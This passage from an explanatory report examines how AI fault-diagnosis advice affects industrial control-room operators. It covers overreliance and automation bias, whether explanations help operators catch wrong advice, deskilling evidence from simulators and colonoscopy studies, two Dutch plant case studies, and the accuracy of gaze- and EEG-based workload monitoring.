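The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, although the third scenario came close. The AI first advised switching the cooling to manual and changing the flow, which could not fix the fault. It suggested calling the supervisor only after that had failed. The analyses do not include how many people followed the first suggestion or whether it made them doubt the later ones. Human advice was no more effective in that scenario. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them concentrated on it alone because the other alarms kept drawing their attention.

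People who worked faster with the AI may also have understood the plant less well. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the situation awareness of 25 people who had the AI with that of 23 who did not. Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. The AI group scored significantly lower on questions asked during the task, but the groups did not differ in how they rated their own awareness afterwards. The researchers favour the interpretation that people with the AI relied on it too much and understood the situation less than those who had worked through the procedure.

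The questions may account for part of the gap. The question list published by Amazu and colleagues has separate wording for the AI group, including questions about what the system's suggestion concerned and whether it was clear. A researcher scored each spoken answer from 1 to 5, so a lower score might reflect a harder question or the scorer's expectations. The two groups rated their overall workload about the same, but the AI group reported less frustration.

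Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for physical signs of mental effort in recordings from 41 participants in the same experimental programme, 21 of whom had the AI. Pupils widen when people think hard, and during critical alarms the AI group's pupils were smaller, at about 3.3 millimetres against 3.5 to 3.6 (p = 0.003). The AI group's heart rate was seven to nine beats a minute lower, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for each person's resting rate (p = 0.148). The 2024 analysis, which did not make that adjustment, found a borderline difference, so part of the gap probably existed before the test began. Skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

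Mietkiewicz and colleagues take the AI group's smaller pupils as strong evidence that the AI reduced mental load. That is plausible, but pupil size did not differ between scenarios (p = 0.77), although the third was far harder than the first. If pupil size had tracked mental effort closely, pupils should have widened in the alarm flood. The AI group also had an extra panel on its screen, and the light from it could have affected pupil size. Even if the AI did reduce effort, pupil size cannot show whether the advice freed operators to think about the plant or led them to stop thinking about it.

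### Evidence from professional operators

Few of these participants had worked in a control room, and experienced operators might weigh advice differently. The best evidence on professionals comes from nuclear power, where researchers can test licensed crews in full-scope simulators that reproduce the whole plant and its controls. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have studied automation this way for many years. In a published reply to another researcher, they say they build knowledge from experiments in complex work rather than mainly from theoretical models "of questionable predictive value".

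Research on automation transparency examines whether operators perform better when they can see what the automation is doing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) write in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that automation must be understandable and predictable to operators if it is to reduce costs and keep plants safe. Under the transparency principle, a display should directly show the automation's goals, activities and effects. Supporters expect this to help operators understand the automation better and rely on it more appropriately.

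*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three simulator experiments with licensed crews. The first two added displays for automation that works on individual components, such as controllers and interlocks, which block an action under unsafe conditions. In the third, software with its own displays carried out the plant's procedures. Such software can take a reactor from cold start-up to half power while the crew supervises. The experiments found benefits for human performance, but the results varied.

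This kind of transparency gives operators only part of what they need from AI advice. An interlock display shows a fact, for example that a valve closed because the interlock acted, but a display of an AI diagnosis shows an inference, which can be wrong however clearly it is presented. Seeing how the system reached a wrong diagnosis helps only if the operator can recognise the mistake.

A common prediction, often called the lumberjack model because a taller tree falls harder, is that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but makes performance worse when the automation fails. An earlier analysis that combined many studies supported this. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argued that the support was weak for complex work. They also tested the prediction with expert operators on realistic tasks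 in a full-scope simulator, and did not find the trade-off.

This is evidence against the idea that automation inevitably weakens people's response to a failure. But such experiments tend to be small because licensed crews are scarce, and a small experiment can miss a real effect. Automation that stops working is also easier to notice than an AI system that keeps working and gives a plausible but wrong cause.

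*Novices as models of expert operators*, which summarises experiments at a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, found that students and experts faced comparable cognitive demands under a method called "equal but different". Researchers can therefore use students to look for tasks that would overload a professional operator. But judging advice depends on knowing what a fault looks like, and students may not resemble experts in that respect.

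### When the advice is wrong

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they gave control-room operators deliberately wrong AI advice and counted how often the operators followed it. Studies of automation in emergency procedures tend to measure other things. For example, *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, by Qing, Liu and colleagues, examined mental workload and situation awareness in a nuclear plant. Other researchers have studied cyberattacks by showing licensed nuclear operators false instrument readings in a simulator. That tests whether a crew can detect bad data, but not whether it defers to a system that misinterprets good data.

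The closest industrial study of explanations is very small. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) asked three experienced operators of a car factory's press line to deal with four machine faults using two interfaces. One showed only a warning and an error code. The other added the cause, a sign of the system's confidence and a recommended action. Apak observed steadier trust and better awareness with the second.

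Apak acknowledges that with three participants, the result describes only those people. The second interface added several features at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommended action. The operators also saw the same faults under both conditions, which may be why they did better the second time. Steadier trust is not necessarily better justified, since an operator can consistently trust wrong warnings.

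Researchers in aviation and medicine have run experiments with deliberately wrong advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable and some without. Students with the aid were worse at monitoring than those without it, and missed events that it did not flag. They also followed its recommendations when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

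Both errors can occur in a control room. In the first, an operator overlooks rising pressure because the AI has not mentioned it. In the second, the operator closes a valve because the AI advises it, although the trend on the next screen shows the flow is already low. The overreliance rate includes only the second kind unless researchers also treat the AI's silence as an output.

The evidence from medicine is stronger because it comes from professionals. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience only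 partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

It is uncertain how well findings from radiology apply to industrial plants. A radiologist has the relevant image on the screen, while an operator must piece together evidence from many trends, some of which may be wrong. Wrong suggestions should therefore be harder to catch in a plant. But a plant responds to the operator's actions, so a mistake can become visible within minutes, when the operator may still have time to reverse it.

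### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

Showing operators an AI's reasons may not help them reject bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on online reviews and law-school admission questions. People with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

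This means that the explanations reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. If the AI is right most of the time, the two effects can roughly cancel out in the average score, or the average can even rise. A plant owner who compared only average scores before and after adding explanations could therefore miss that operators were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

One reason is that an explanation makes the system look competent. Operators can reasonably assume that a colleague who explains a fault in detail understands it, but a language model can write an equally detailed explanation of the wrong fault, as o1-preview did in the FaultExplainer tests. Comparing that explanation with the readings it cited would not have exposed the mistake.

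*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European research project with industrial partners, reports that operators often do not distinguish a model from the software that explains it, as designers do. A clear explanation may therefore lead them to trust a poor model, or a confusing one to distrust a good model. Some users in the project also thought that AI could outperform them because it draws on more data. That may be true on average, but an operator who believes it has little reason to check a particular answer.

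The other reason is that checking takes time. An explanation that takes four minutes to verify is of little use to an operator who has five minutes to act. Suppose that in 100 upsets the advice is wrong 5 times, and following wrong advice always leads to a trip. An operator who never checks will have 5 trips. If careful checking catches every error but the delay causes 8 trips that prompt action would have prevented, an operator who checks will have 8. If a better display shortens the check so that delay causes only 1 trip, checking becomes the better policy.

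So an operator who accepts advice without checking it may be making a reasonable choice with the time and tools available. Training operators to be more critical will not change this trade-off, but making checks quicker will. The trade-off also changes if wrong advice can cause something worse than a trip, because a slow check may then be justified even if the delay causes several avoidable shutdowns. An operator in the middle of an alarm flood will have difficulty working out which case applies.

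In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with people who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. This helps reconcile the conflicting findings, because an explanation that only supports an answer gives people a reason to accept it, while one that makes errors easy to spot also lets them reject a wrong answer.

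The EXPLAIN project came across the same difference in electronics manufacturing, where an inspection system highlighted the part of a photograph that had led it to reject a circuit board. Users suggested that an unclear or incorrect highlight could be a sign that the model had misread the image. An inspector can check the highlighted spot for a defect within a second or two. A plant operator cannot check a list of the sensors that contributed most to an alarm as quickly, because the operator cannot look inside the vessel.

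### Changing what the operator sees

**Showing uncertainty.** A system can show how uncertain its predictions are, so that operators know when to look more closely. The EXPLAIN guidebook recommends this for both forecasts and fault detection, because a prediction without an indication of uncertainty can mislead. The EXPLAIN project tried it on a dashboard for flotation, a process that separates minerals from crushed ore. The dashboard drew a band around each forecast to show the range of likely values, and some users understood the band better than others.

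In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with AI help. Showing the AI's confidence led people to rely on it more when it was confident and less when it was not. But it did not improve their final decisions, probably because they knew too little that the AI did not already know. Operators can often do better because they may have information the AI lacks, such as a colleague's radio report that a pump is under repair. Showing uncertainty should therefore help most when the operator has such a source to turn to, but it will do harm if the stated confidence is badly calibrated.

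If operators commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, they have to look at the plant, and a disagreement shows them that something needs checking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested this and two related designs on choices about healthier meals. One design showed the AI's suggestion only after people had made their own decision, another only when they asked for it, and a third after a delay. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most.

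That is a reason to be cautious about choosing an interface from satisfaction surveys. Operators of a German power plant who tried one of the EXPLAIN dashboards wanted it available on demand rather than always visible, which resembles the second version. They also wanted the AI only to alert them and to leave the final judgment to them. These preferences may be sound, but the project's published user feedback covers what people found helpful, not whether they could tell right advice from wrong.

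Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice takes time. An operator with ten minutes of warning might be able to do it, but one whose reactor will trip in two minutes cannot. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a similar division in their 2024 paper, with AI advice used when time is short and traditional procedures when it is not. But the AI then has the most influence when the operator is least able to check it. Committing first might also make operators defend a wrong diagnosis against a correct AI, which would replace overreliance with underreliance.

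Of the three remedies, making checks quick best fits the pressures of a control room, because it reduces the time and effort that lead people to skip checks. Designers can place the evidence that would contradict a diagnosis next to the diagnosis. When GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed a loss of reactant A in the FaultExplainer tests, a plot showing A's flow rising beside the claim would have let an operator quickly question it.

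The power plant dashboard in the EXPLAIN project similarly plotted the actual signal against the trend the model predicted for normal running. Operators mostly found this very helpful, since with their existing systems they had to make the comparison by hand. They also valued seeing similar past events, especially with logbook entries showing how colleagues had responded. On the flotation dashboard, however, users sometimes found past trends confusing when the display drew them over current data.

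This kind of check still depends on the model, because the expected trend comes from the same software that raised the alarm. If the model has learned the wrong normal behaviour, the plot will contain the same error. Independent evidence is better, such as a second instrument's reading or a field operator's inspection of the pump. A display could show the quickest independent check for each suggested cause and estimate how long it will take.

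Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "what if" display that would show the likely consequences of a recommended action before the operator takes it. Their influence diagram could support this because it already models future states of the plant. If the operator acts and the pressure does not fall as predicted, the mismatch would be an early sign that the diagnosis was wrong. They have not yet tested whether operators would notice the mismatch in time.

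## Do operators lose skill when software does the diagnosing?

Most remedies for overreliance assume that operators can recognise a wrong diagnosis. Operators learn to do this largely by diagnosing faults themselves, and they get less practice when AI does the diagnosing. Researchers call it deskilling when people lose the ability to do a task, or never acquire it, because a machine now does it.

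### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task that they can specify.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
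3. Taking over requires skill in controlling the process by hand and in diagnosing faults. Both skills fade without use, and normal running no longer exercises them.
4. Operators take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

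Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) illustrates skill loss with the task of moving a process from one level to another by hand. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged changes and the process settles quickly. An inexperienced one overcorrects, and the output swings around the target. After years of watching automatic control, a veteran may perform like a beginner. During a fault, that operator also has trouble telling whether the swings come from the plant or from their own corrections.

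In 1983, people still did most of the diagnosis in plants, and Bainbridge noted that operators who dealt with frequent alarms got plenty of practice at thinking about the process. AI that identifies the cause of a problem takes over much of that thinking. Bainbridge foresaw this, writing that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in "being 'intelligent'".

Operators can lack skill for different reasons, which need different remedies. Some forget skills they once had, which Bainbridge compared to forgetting a school subject after passing the exam and not thinking about it since. Others arrive after the automation and never learn the skills. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had built up under manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have.

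The third is losing the feel for how a particular plant is running that day. An operator in manual control has a mental picture of what the process has been doing and what it will do next, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this feel. Even a skilled operator who has only been watching lacks it, and has to make the first decisions in an emergency with very little information. The AI group's lower situation awareness in the formaldehyde experiment may be an example of this loss, since an hour's use is too short for anyone to forget a skill.

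### How fast a plant skill fades

The best-controlled evidence on forgetting comes from *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* by Frank and Kluge (2018), two psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They reported three experiments, each with 80 engineering students who had never run a plant. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right times. The start-up had at least 13 steps and a time limit of three or four minutes.

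Training took two hours and ended with four attempts without the manual. A week later, three of the four groups had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised the start-up four more times with the manual, one had a single test without it, and one did written exercises about the procedure. The fourth group did nothing. After another week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table gives the average output for the group that practised and the group that had no refresher:

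| Start-up procedure | No refresher: after training, then two weeks later | Practice: after training, then two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 337 litres, then 83 | 329 litres, then 207 |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 396 litres, then 19 | 378 litres, then 106 |
| Two sequences at the same time | 490 litres, then 44 | 435 litres, then 294 |

In the fixed-order experiment, the share of possible mistakes that students made rose from 11% to 53% without a refresher and from 20% to 26% with practice.

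The scoring exaggerates these declines. Frank and Kluge took each student's best of four attempts as the level after training but counted only the first attempt two weeks later, so a student who had forgotten nothing would probably still have scored lower the second time. The comparison between groups is sounder because the same rule applied to all of them.

The task in the middle row is the closest to what operators do in an abnormal situation, because students had to read a temperature and choose the next steps based on it. But choosing between two memorised endings is much simpler than finding the cause of a fault. This row also has the worst results. Even the group that practised kept only about a quarter of its output, and the three refreshers taken together were not clearly better than no refresher (p = 0.074 for output).

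Professional operators have thousands of hours of practice and should forget more slowly than students with two hours. Frank and Kluge accept this, and limit their findings to novices and to gaps of a few weeks. But they add that experience does not fully prevent skill loss, and that time spent on the task itself matters more than years in the job. By that measure, an operator with twenty years' service who has left diagnosis to software for the last five has at most fifteen years' experience of diagnosing.

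A second study tested the effect of automation more directly. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), the consultant Dave Strobhar describes research by James Henry at Lamar University in Texas. Advanced process control is software that sits above the regulatory loops and makes many of the adjustments an operator would otherwise make. Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane, and then left the advanced control on for different lengths of time.

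Participants had lost about 10% of their skill after one week. After two weeks without touching the process, their accuracy had dropped from 60% to about 30%, where it stayed whether the automation ran for three weeks or six. Strobhar expects working operators to score higher but show the same pattern. His guess is reasonable, but he founded the industry centre that commissioned the study, and nobody in the interview reports a test on operators.

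If the pattern does hold, real faults are too rare to keep operators in practice. Suppose a plant has 30 abnormal situations a year, spread evenly over five shift crews. Each crew deals with six, or about one every nine weeks, so its operators would be out of practice even before the plant used AI. If AI then diagnoses five of the six, each crew diagnoses one fault a year by itself.

### The endoscopists who worked with AI

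Neither experiment involved AI or professionals. No researcher appears to have measured how well control-room operators diagnose faults before and after their plant introduced AI, so the closest evidence from real workplaces comes from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had worked in medicine for nearly 28 years on average. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Late in 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

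The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The cause of the fall is harder to establish. The patients in the second period differed somewhat from those in the first, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to clear their waiting lists. The centres did almost twice as many examinations as before. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed.

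Another of their results is a reason for caution. In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. The adjusted difference was not significant, but AI should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that busier doctors found fewer, with or without AI.

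Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten anything, because they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in those months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. Such a change in attention may reverse quickly.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

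| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between AI and no AI when their results fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI, so the harm may be temporary. The Norwegian trial used a different measure of success, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, so it could have missed a modest loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal.

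For plants, the Polish result is mainly a warning about attention. An operator used to ten minutes' notice from the AI may look at the trends less often, and so be poorly prepared when the forecasting software is down. Neither medical study can show how much an operator would forget, because doctors examine patients every working day, with or without AI, while an operator may go weeks without a fault to diagnose. The Norwegian finding is therefore less reassuring for a plant than for a hospital.

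### Two Dutch plants

Experiments measure skill under conditions that researchers choose, but in a real plant, managers and engineers decide how much diagnosing the operators still do. *Process industry disrupted*, by Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, gives a rare account of how those decisions were made at two plants adopting data-analysis tools. One was a chemical plant whose tool was still in development, and the other was a pharmaceutical plant that had recently begun using one.

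The researchers did their fieldwork from late 2019 to early 2021, mostly by video because of the pandemic. They held interviews, observed meetings and went on tours in which an operator carried a tablet around the site. They list 18 interviewees by job, mainly managers, engineers, technicians and data analysts. Four have "operator" in their title, and only one of those worked at the chemical plant. Four other companies declined to take part, some because they saw no direct benefit in interviews, so the two that agreed may be more open than most.

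In spring 2020 an academic researcher presented a model of the chemical plant to its staff. He had asked for people in various roles, including operators, so that their different knowledge could help interpret the model. A plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist came, but no operators did. Staff explained that operators had little access to video calls. The plant manager also thought the tool was too immature to show them. He said operators have a repetitive job with heavy responsibility, which demands caution, and a healthy aversion to technology that is not transparent. The group decided to leave the tool with the technologist for the time being.

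The manager's reasons are respectable, and a control room is a poor place to try out an unfinished model. But the dislike of opaque software he described would have been useful in a design meeting.

Some engineers had a lower opinion of operators. One said you should never take an operator's word, and that only four or five in a shift of 30 really understood the process. He thought the rest reasoned "from experience and not from understanding". He also admitted that what operators worked out by tinkering gave the engineers a direction for automation. Another comment was that the people at the panel should in principle do nothing while the plant runs itself.

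These are opinions from a handful of people, and nobody tested the operators. Still, Bainbridge attributed the same attitude to designers, and it can easily become self-fulfilling. If engineers believe that operators do not understand the process, they will design systems that keep operators from intervening, which will give operators fewer chances to understand it.

In one small example, a panel operator wrote out a list of about twenty checks by hand. An engineer proposed printing it automatically and laughed that people had become attached to it. Writing the list may have given the operator a feel for the plant each day. But Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so it may also have been a habit. Nobody seems to have looked into which it was.

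The plant manager said that nobody was losing their job, but that he no longer needed to hire as many new staff. Each shift would have fewer people to make the rounds, and workers feared being responsible for the whole plant with only three of them on duty. The faults were changing as well. Operators used to fix a leaking pipe themselves, but now they should be able to deal with a crashed program, and the manager described the work as "getting more abstract". So each remaining operator needs a wider range of skills and has fewer colleagues to learn them from.

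At the pharmaceutical plant, by contrast, a senior operator's colleagues had stopped logging in to the tool. He recalled that it had once emailed a warning that a tank's contents were becoming more acidic before the regular system showed anything, which let him fix the problem early. But the tool needed a second screen, which he could not watch for eight hours, and it was unclear what some of its alarms were for. A data analyst at the plant similarly complained that a model may flag a process that needs operators' attention but be unable to show why.

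A tool that operators ignore will neither deskill nor help them. The plant's staff used to present a finished model and ask operators what they thought, but had since switched to asking first which production problems were hard to identify.

### Can AI keep what the experts know?

Many experienced operators are retiring, and their skills will leave with them whether or not a plant buys AI. Strobhar uses this point to argue for automation, since advanced control behaves like an experienced operator no matter who is on shift. Honeywell makes a similar promise for its platform, and its project with Chevron searches old records for the actions that ended past upsets. For a plant about to lose its experienced operators, a searchable record of what they did is better than nothing.

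Plant records contain only part of what an expert knows. They show which valve an operator moved and when, but much less about why the operator moved it or which other causes they ruled out first. Carefully written logbook entries fill some of the gap, and interviews with operators before they retire could fill more.

The store also needs new material, because plants change. If operators follow the AI's advice in most upsets, new records will increasingly consist of the AI's recommendations carried out by people. Automation also reduces the operators' tinkering that the engineer relied on to show him what to automate. Strobhar's own conclusion is mixed. He repeats an operator's remark that advanced control makes good operators better and bad operators worse, and warns that new staff who rely on it entirely will perform poorly when it switches off.

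Some evidence suggests that AI can train novices, but it is limited. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but when they later worked without it, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better than at the start. By then they had been in the study for almost two years on average, long enough to expect some improvement from experience alone. The trial had no comparison group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI slowed their learning.

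Pointing to the answer, as the AI in that trial did, is different from teaching. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of research on complex skills, reports that people learn and retain these skills better when they get feedback during initial training, and when tools guide their gaze to the relevant information. Control room software could do both by asking a trainee for a diagnosis, then showing which trends an expert would have looked at. Much the same program that makes a novice dependent could be a good tutor if it gave its answer after the trainee had tried.

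### Drills, unaided practice and a say in the design

Practice on a simulator is the best-supported remedy for forgetting. Frank and Kluge found that students who practised the procedure again made fewer mistakes than those who took a single test or did written exercises. The half-hour practice session also took no longer than the alternatives in their study.

*Counteracting skill decay* (2014), which reports an earlier pair of experiments by the same researchers, found that written rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge helped people remember what they knew about a start-up, but their ability to carry it out still declined somewhat. Repeating or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. Strobhar's centre is considering short videos and quiz questions as a cheaper substitute for simulators, but these results suggest they may help operators remember facts without preserving their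 ability to act on them.

Evidence from the chemical industry is limited but encouraging. *What should I do now?* describes two field studies of short refreshers in the industry, which has no standard for such training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality and then made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people attended three game-like teamwork sessions during their normal work and used more of the skills afterwards. Both studies were small, and the virtual-reality one involved trainees, so it provides little evidence about experienced operators.

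According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and still pictures are enough for teaching operators to recognise faults from steady readings on a control panel. Teaching them to recognise faults from changes over time takes a simulator that shows those changes, and training fast reactions takes an accurate copy of the plant. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

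Simulator sessions don't help operators get a feel for how the plant is running today. For that, they need to work on the live process. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Strobhar says some plants already switch off their advanced control for a week at a time, which he considers very expensive training because the software earns money whenever it runs. He thinks an hour per shift might work better, but he has no data on how much is enough. The quick fall in the Lamar results also suggests that short, frequent sessions would do more than long, rare ones.

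AI diagnosis is much easier to switch off than advanced control, since hiding its answer does not change how the plant runs. The software could keep running in the background while an operator diagnoses a minor upset alone, and show its conclusion afterwards or as soon as time runs short. Crews could also practice on recordings of old upsets during quiet shifts, when a mistake would do no harm. Hiding a good diagnosis during a serious abnormal situation would be unsafe, so operators have to practice beforehand.

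Vegter and colleagues recommend that operators help develop the AI, give feedback while the plant introduces it, and be able to adapt it to the way they see the process. This addresses the causes they observed, but no experiment shows that it preserves skill. It should at least produce tools that show operators the evidence they reason with. Strobhar's centre has found that the screens for advanced control tend to suit engineers better than operators. Bainbridge went further, arguing that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when these are not the most efficient.

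All of this takes time away from the panel. If the owner has already used the AI to justify smaller shifts, there may be nobody to cover for an operator who is on the simulator. Before deciding how many people to employ, the owner should therefore allow time for practice and consider that an operator who cannot diagnose a fault alone is a weaker check on the AI.

An owner can also check whether operators are losing skill by having each one diagnose the same kinds of simulated fault without help, once before installing the software and again every few months. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a decline only because the Polish centres had records of how well their doctors worked before the AI arrived. Once operators have used AI for a year or two, a plant can no longer get that baseline.

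## What can software learn about an operator, and what may the employer do with it?

Testing operators with simulated faults every few months can show an owner whether they still diagnose well, but not whether an operator on shift is exhausted, overloaded or focused on the wrong screen. Operator-state monitoring is meant to detect these problems by estimating workload, attention or fatigue from a person's body, gaze or actions. A good estimate could allow someone to help operators before they make a mistake, but it would also give the employer information that operators cannot easily see, correct or withhold.

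### Gaze, brain signals and logs

An eye tracker records where someone looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. Researchers divide the record into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. In *Toward Preventing Accidents in Process Industries by Inferring the Cognitive State*, Das, Iqbal and Bhavsar found that the durations of both varied with participants' mental state during control-room tasks.

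Gaze can also indicate skill. *Fusion of Eye-Tracking and Electroencephalography (EEG) Based Metrics* (Srinivasan, Iqbal and Srinivasan, 2023) cites earlier work in which experts had lower gaze entropy than novices, meaning their attention was less scattered. In its simplest form, entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time spent looking at area i of the screen. Someone who divides their time evenly among 4 areas scores 2 bits, and among 16 areas, 4 bits. A low score is not always good, because an operator who stares at one trend while a fault develops elsewhere would also score close to 0.

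An eye tracker may reveal whether an operator checks the AI's advice. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) mapped the gaze of participants who had AI advice in the formaldehyde plant experiment. One looked only at the AI's steps, another only at the on-screen procedures, and a third compared the two. Safety engineers rarely get such direct evidence of how people use advice. After an accident, a manager could use the same recording to show that an operator had not checked the advice.

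Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the small voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. Theta power, at roughly 4 to 7 cycles a second, tends to rise with mental effort, while alpha power, at roughly 8 to 12, tends to fall. Dividing theta by alpha gives a simple workload index. If theta power rises from 6 to 9 units while alpha falls from 6 to 4.5, the index doubles from 1 to 2.

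*Dynamic assessment of control room operator's cognitive workload using Electroencephalography (EEG)* (2020) reports that theta power from a single dry electrode rose with workload and could also reveal a mismatch between how an operator thought the process worked and how it behaved. But theta power also rises when people get drowsy, so a high reading could come from an operator who has too much to do or one who is falling asleep, and the two need opposite kinds of help.

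Software can learn about an operator from the control system's logs of alarms, screens and valve movements, without extra sensors. *Managing the unexpected* favours these logs partly because operators may find eye trackers and EEG caps intrusive. The logs still need interpretation. The paper treats opening many displays for a task that needs only one as a possible sign of poor situation awareness, but a careful operator might do the same to rule out other causes.

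### How accurate the estimates are

Srinivasan and colleagues recorded ten people dealing with six kinds of disturbance over 81 trials. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to classify the workload in each task. It was right 45% of the time with EEG data alone and about 69% with pupil and gaze data added.

*Multi-class classification of control room operators' cognitive workload* (Iqbal, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2024), a later paper from the group, sorts workload into low, medium and high, and reports that combining the signals raised accuracy by up to 22%. If the three levels were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time. An accuracy of 69% would then be much better than guessing, but it would still mean a wrong answer for almost one task in three, in a laboratory where people sat still and wore or faced good sensors.

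Operators also differ from one another. A pupil size that is wide for one may be normal for another, so a classifier can do worse on operators it was not trained on. *Managing the unexpected* describes a study at the Halden research facility in Norway that used speech, alarms and operators' actions on the displays. Its best classifiers reached 61% accuracy for a crew but averaged 72% when trained on a single operator. Srinivasan and colleagues found a smaller gap, and their model for any operator reached about 67%, but they tested only ten people on a fixed set of tasks.

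Factory data suggests that the problem is general. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, September 2026) describes a wearable system that predicted physical fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers. Its predictions became much less accurate when the researchers applied a model trained on one demographic group to another. An employer that used such a system for everyone could misjudge some groups more often than others without noticing.

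Evidence from professionals in working control rooms is rare. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, studied Australian energy market operators during training and regular work. Cognitive load differed between normal and unexpected events, between people in the same session, and over the course of a session. A single threshold for "overloaded" would therefore suit few of them.

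More fundamentally, researchers have no independent measure of workload to check their estimates against. Questionnaires interrupt the task or rely on memory, and errors and completion times depend on much besides mental effort. Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no reliable method for assessing mental workload across workplaces. They consider physical fatigue monitoring much more mature.

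### Predicting failure from logs

Some researchers predict whether the operator will fail instead of estimating workload. Failure is easier to define than workload because it means the plant did not recover.

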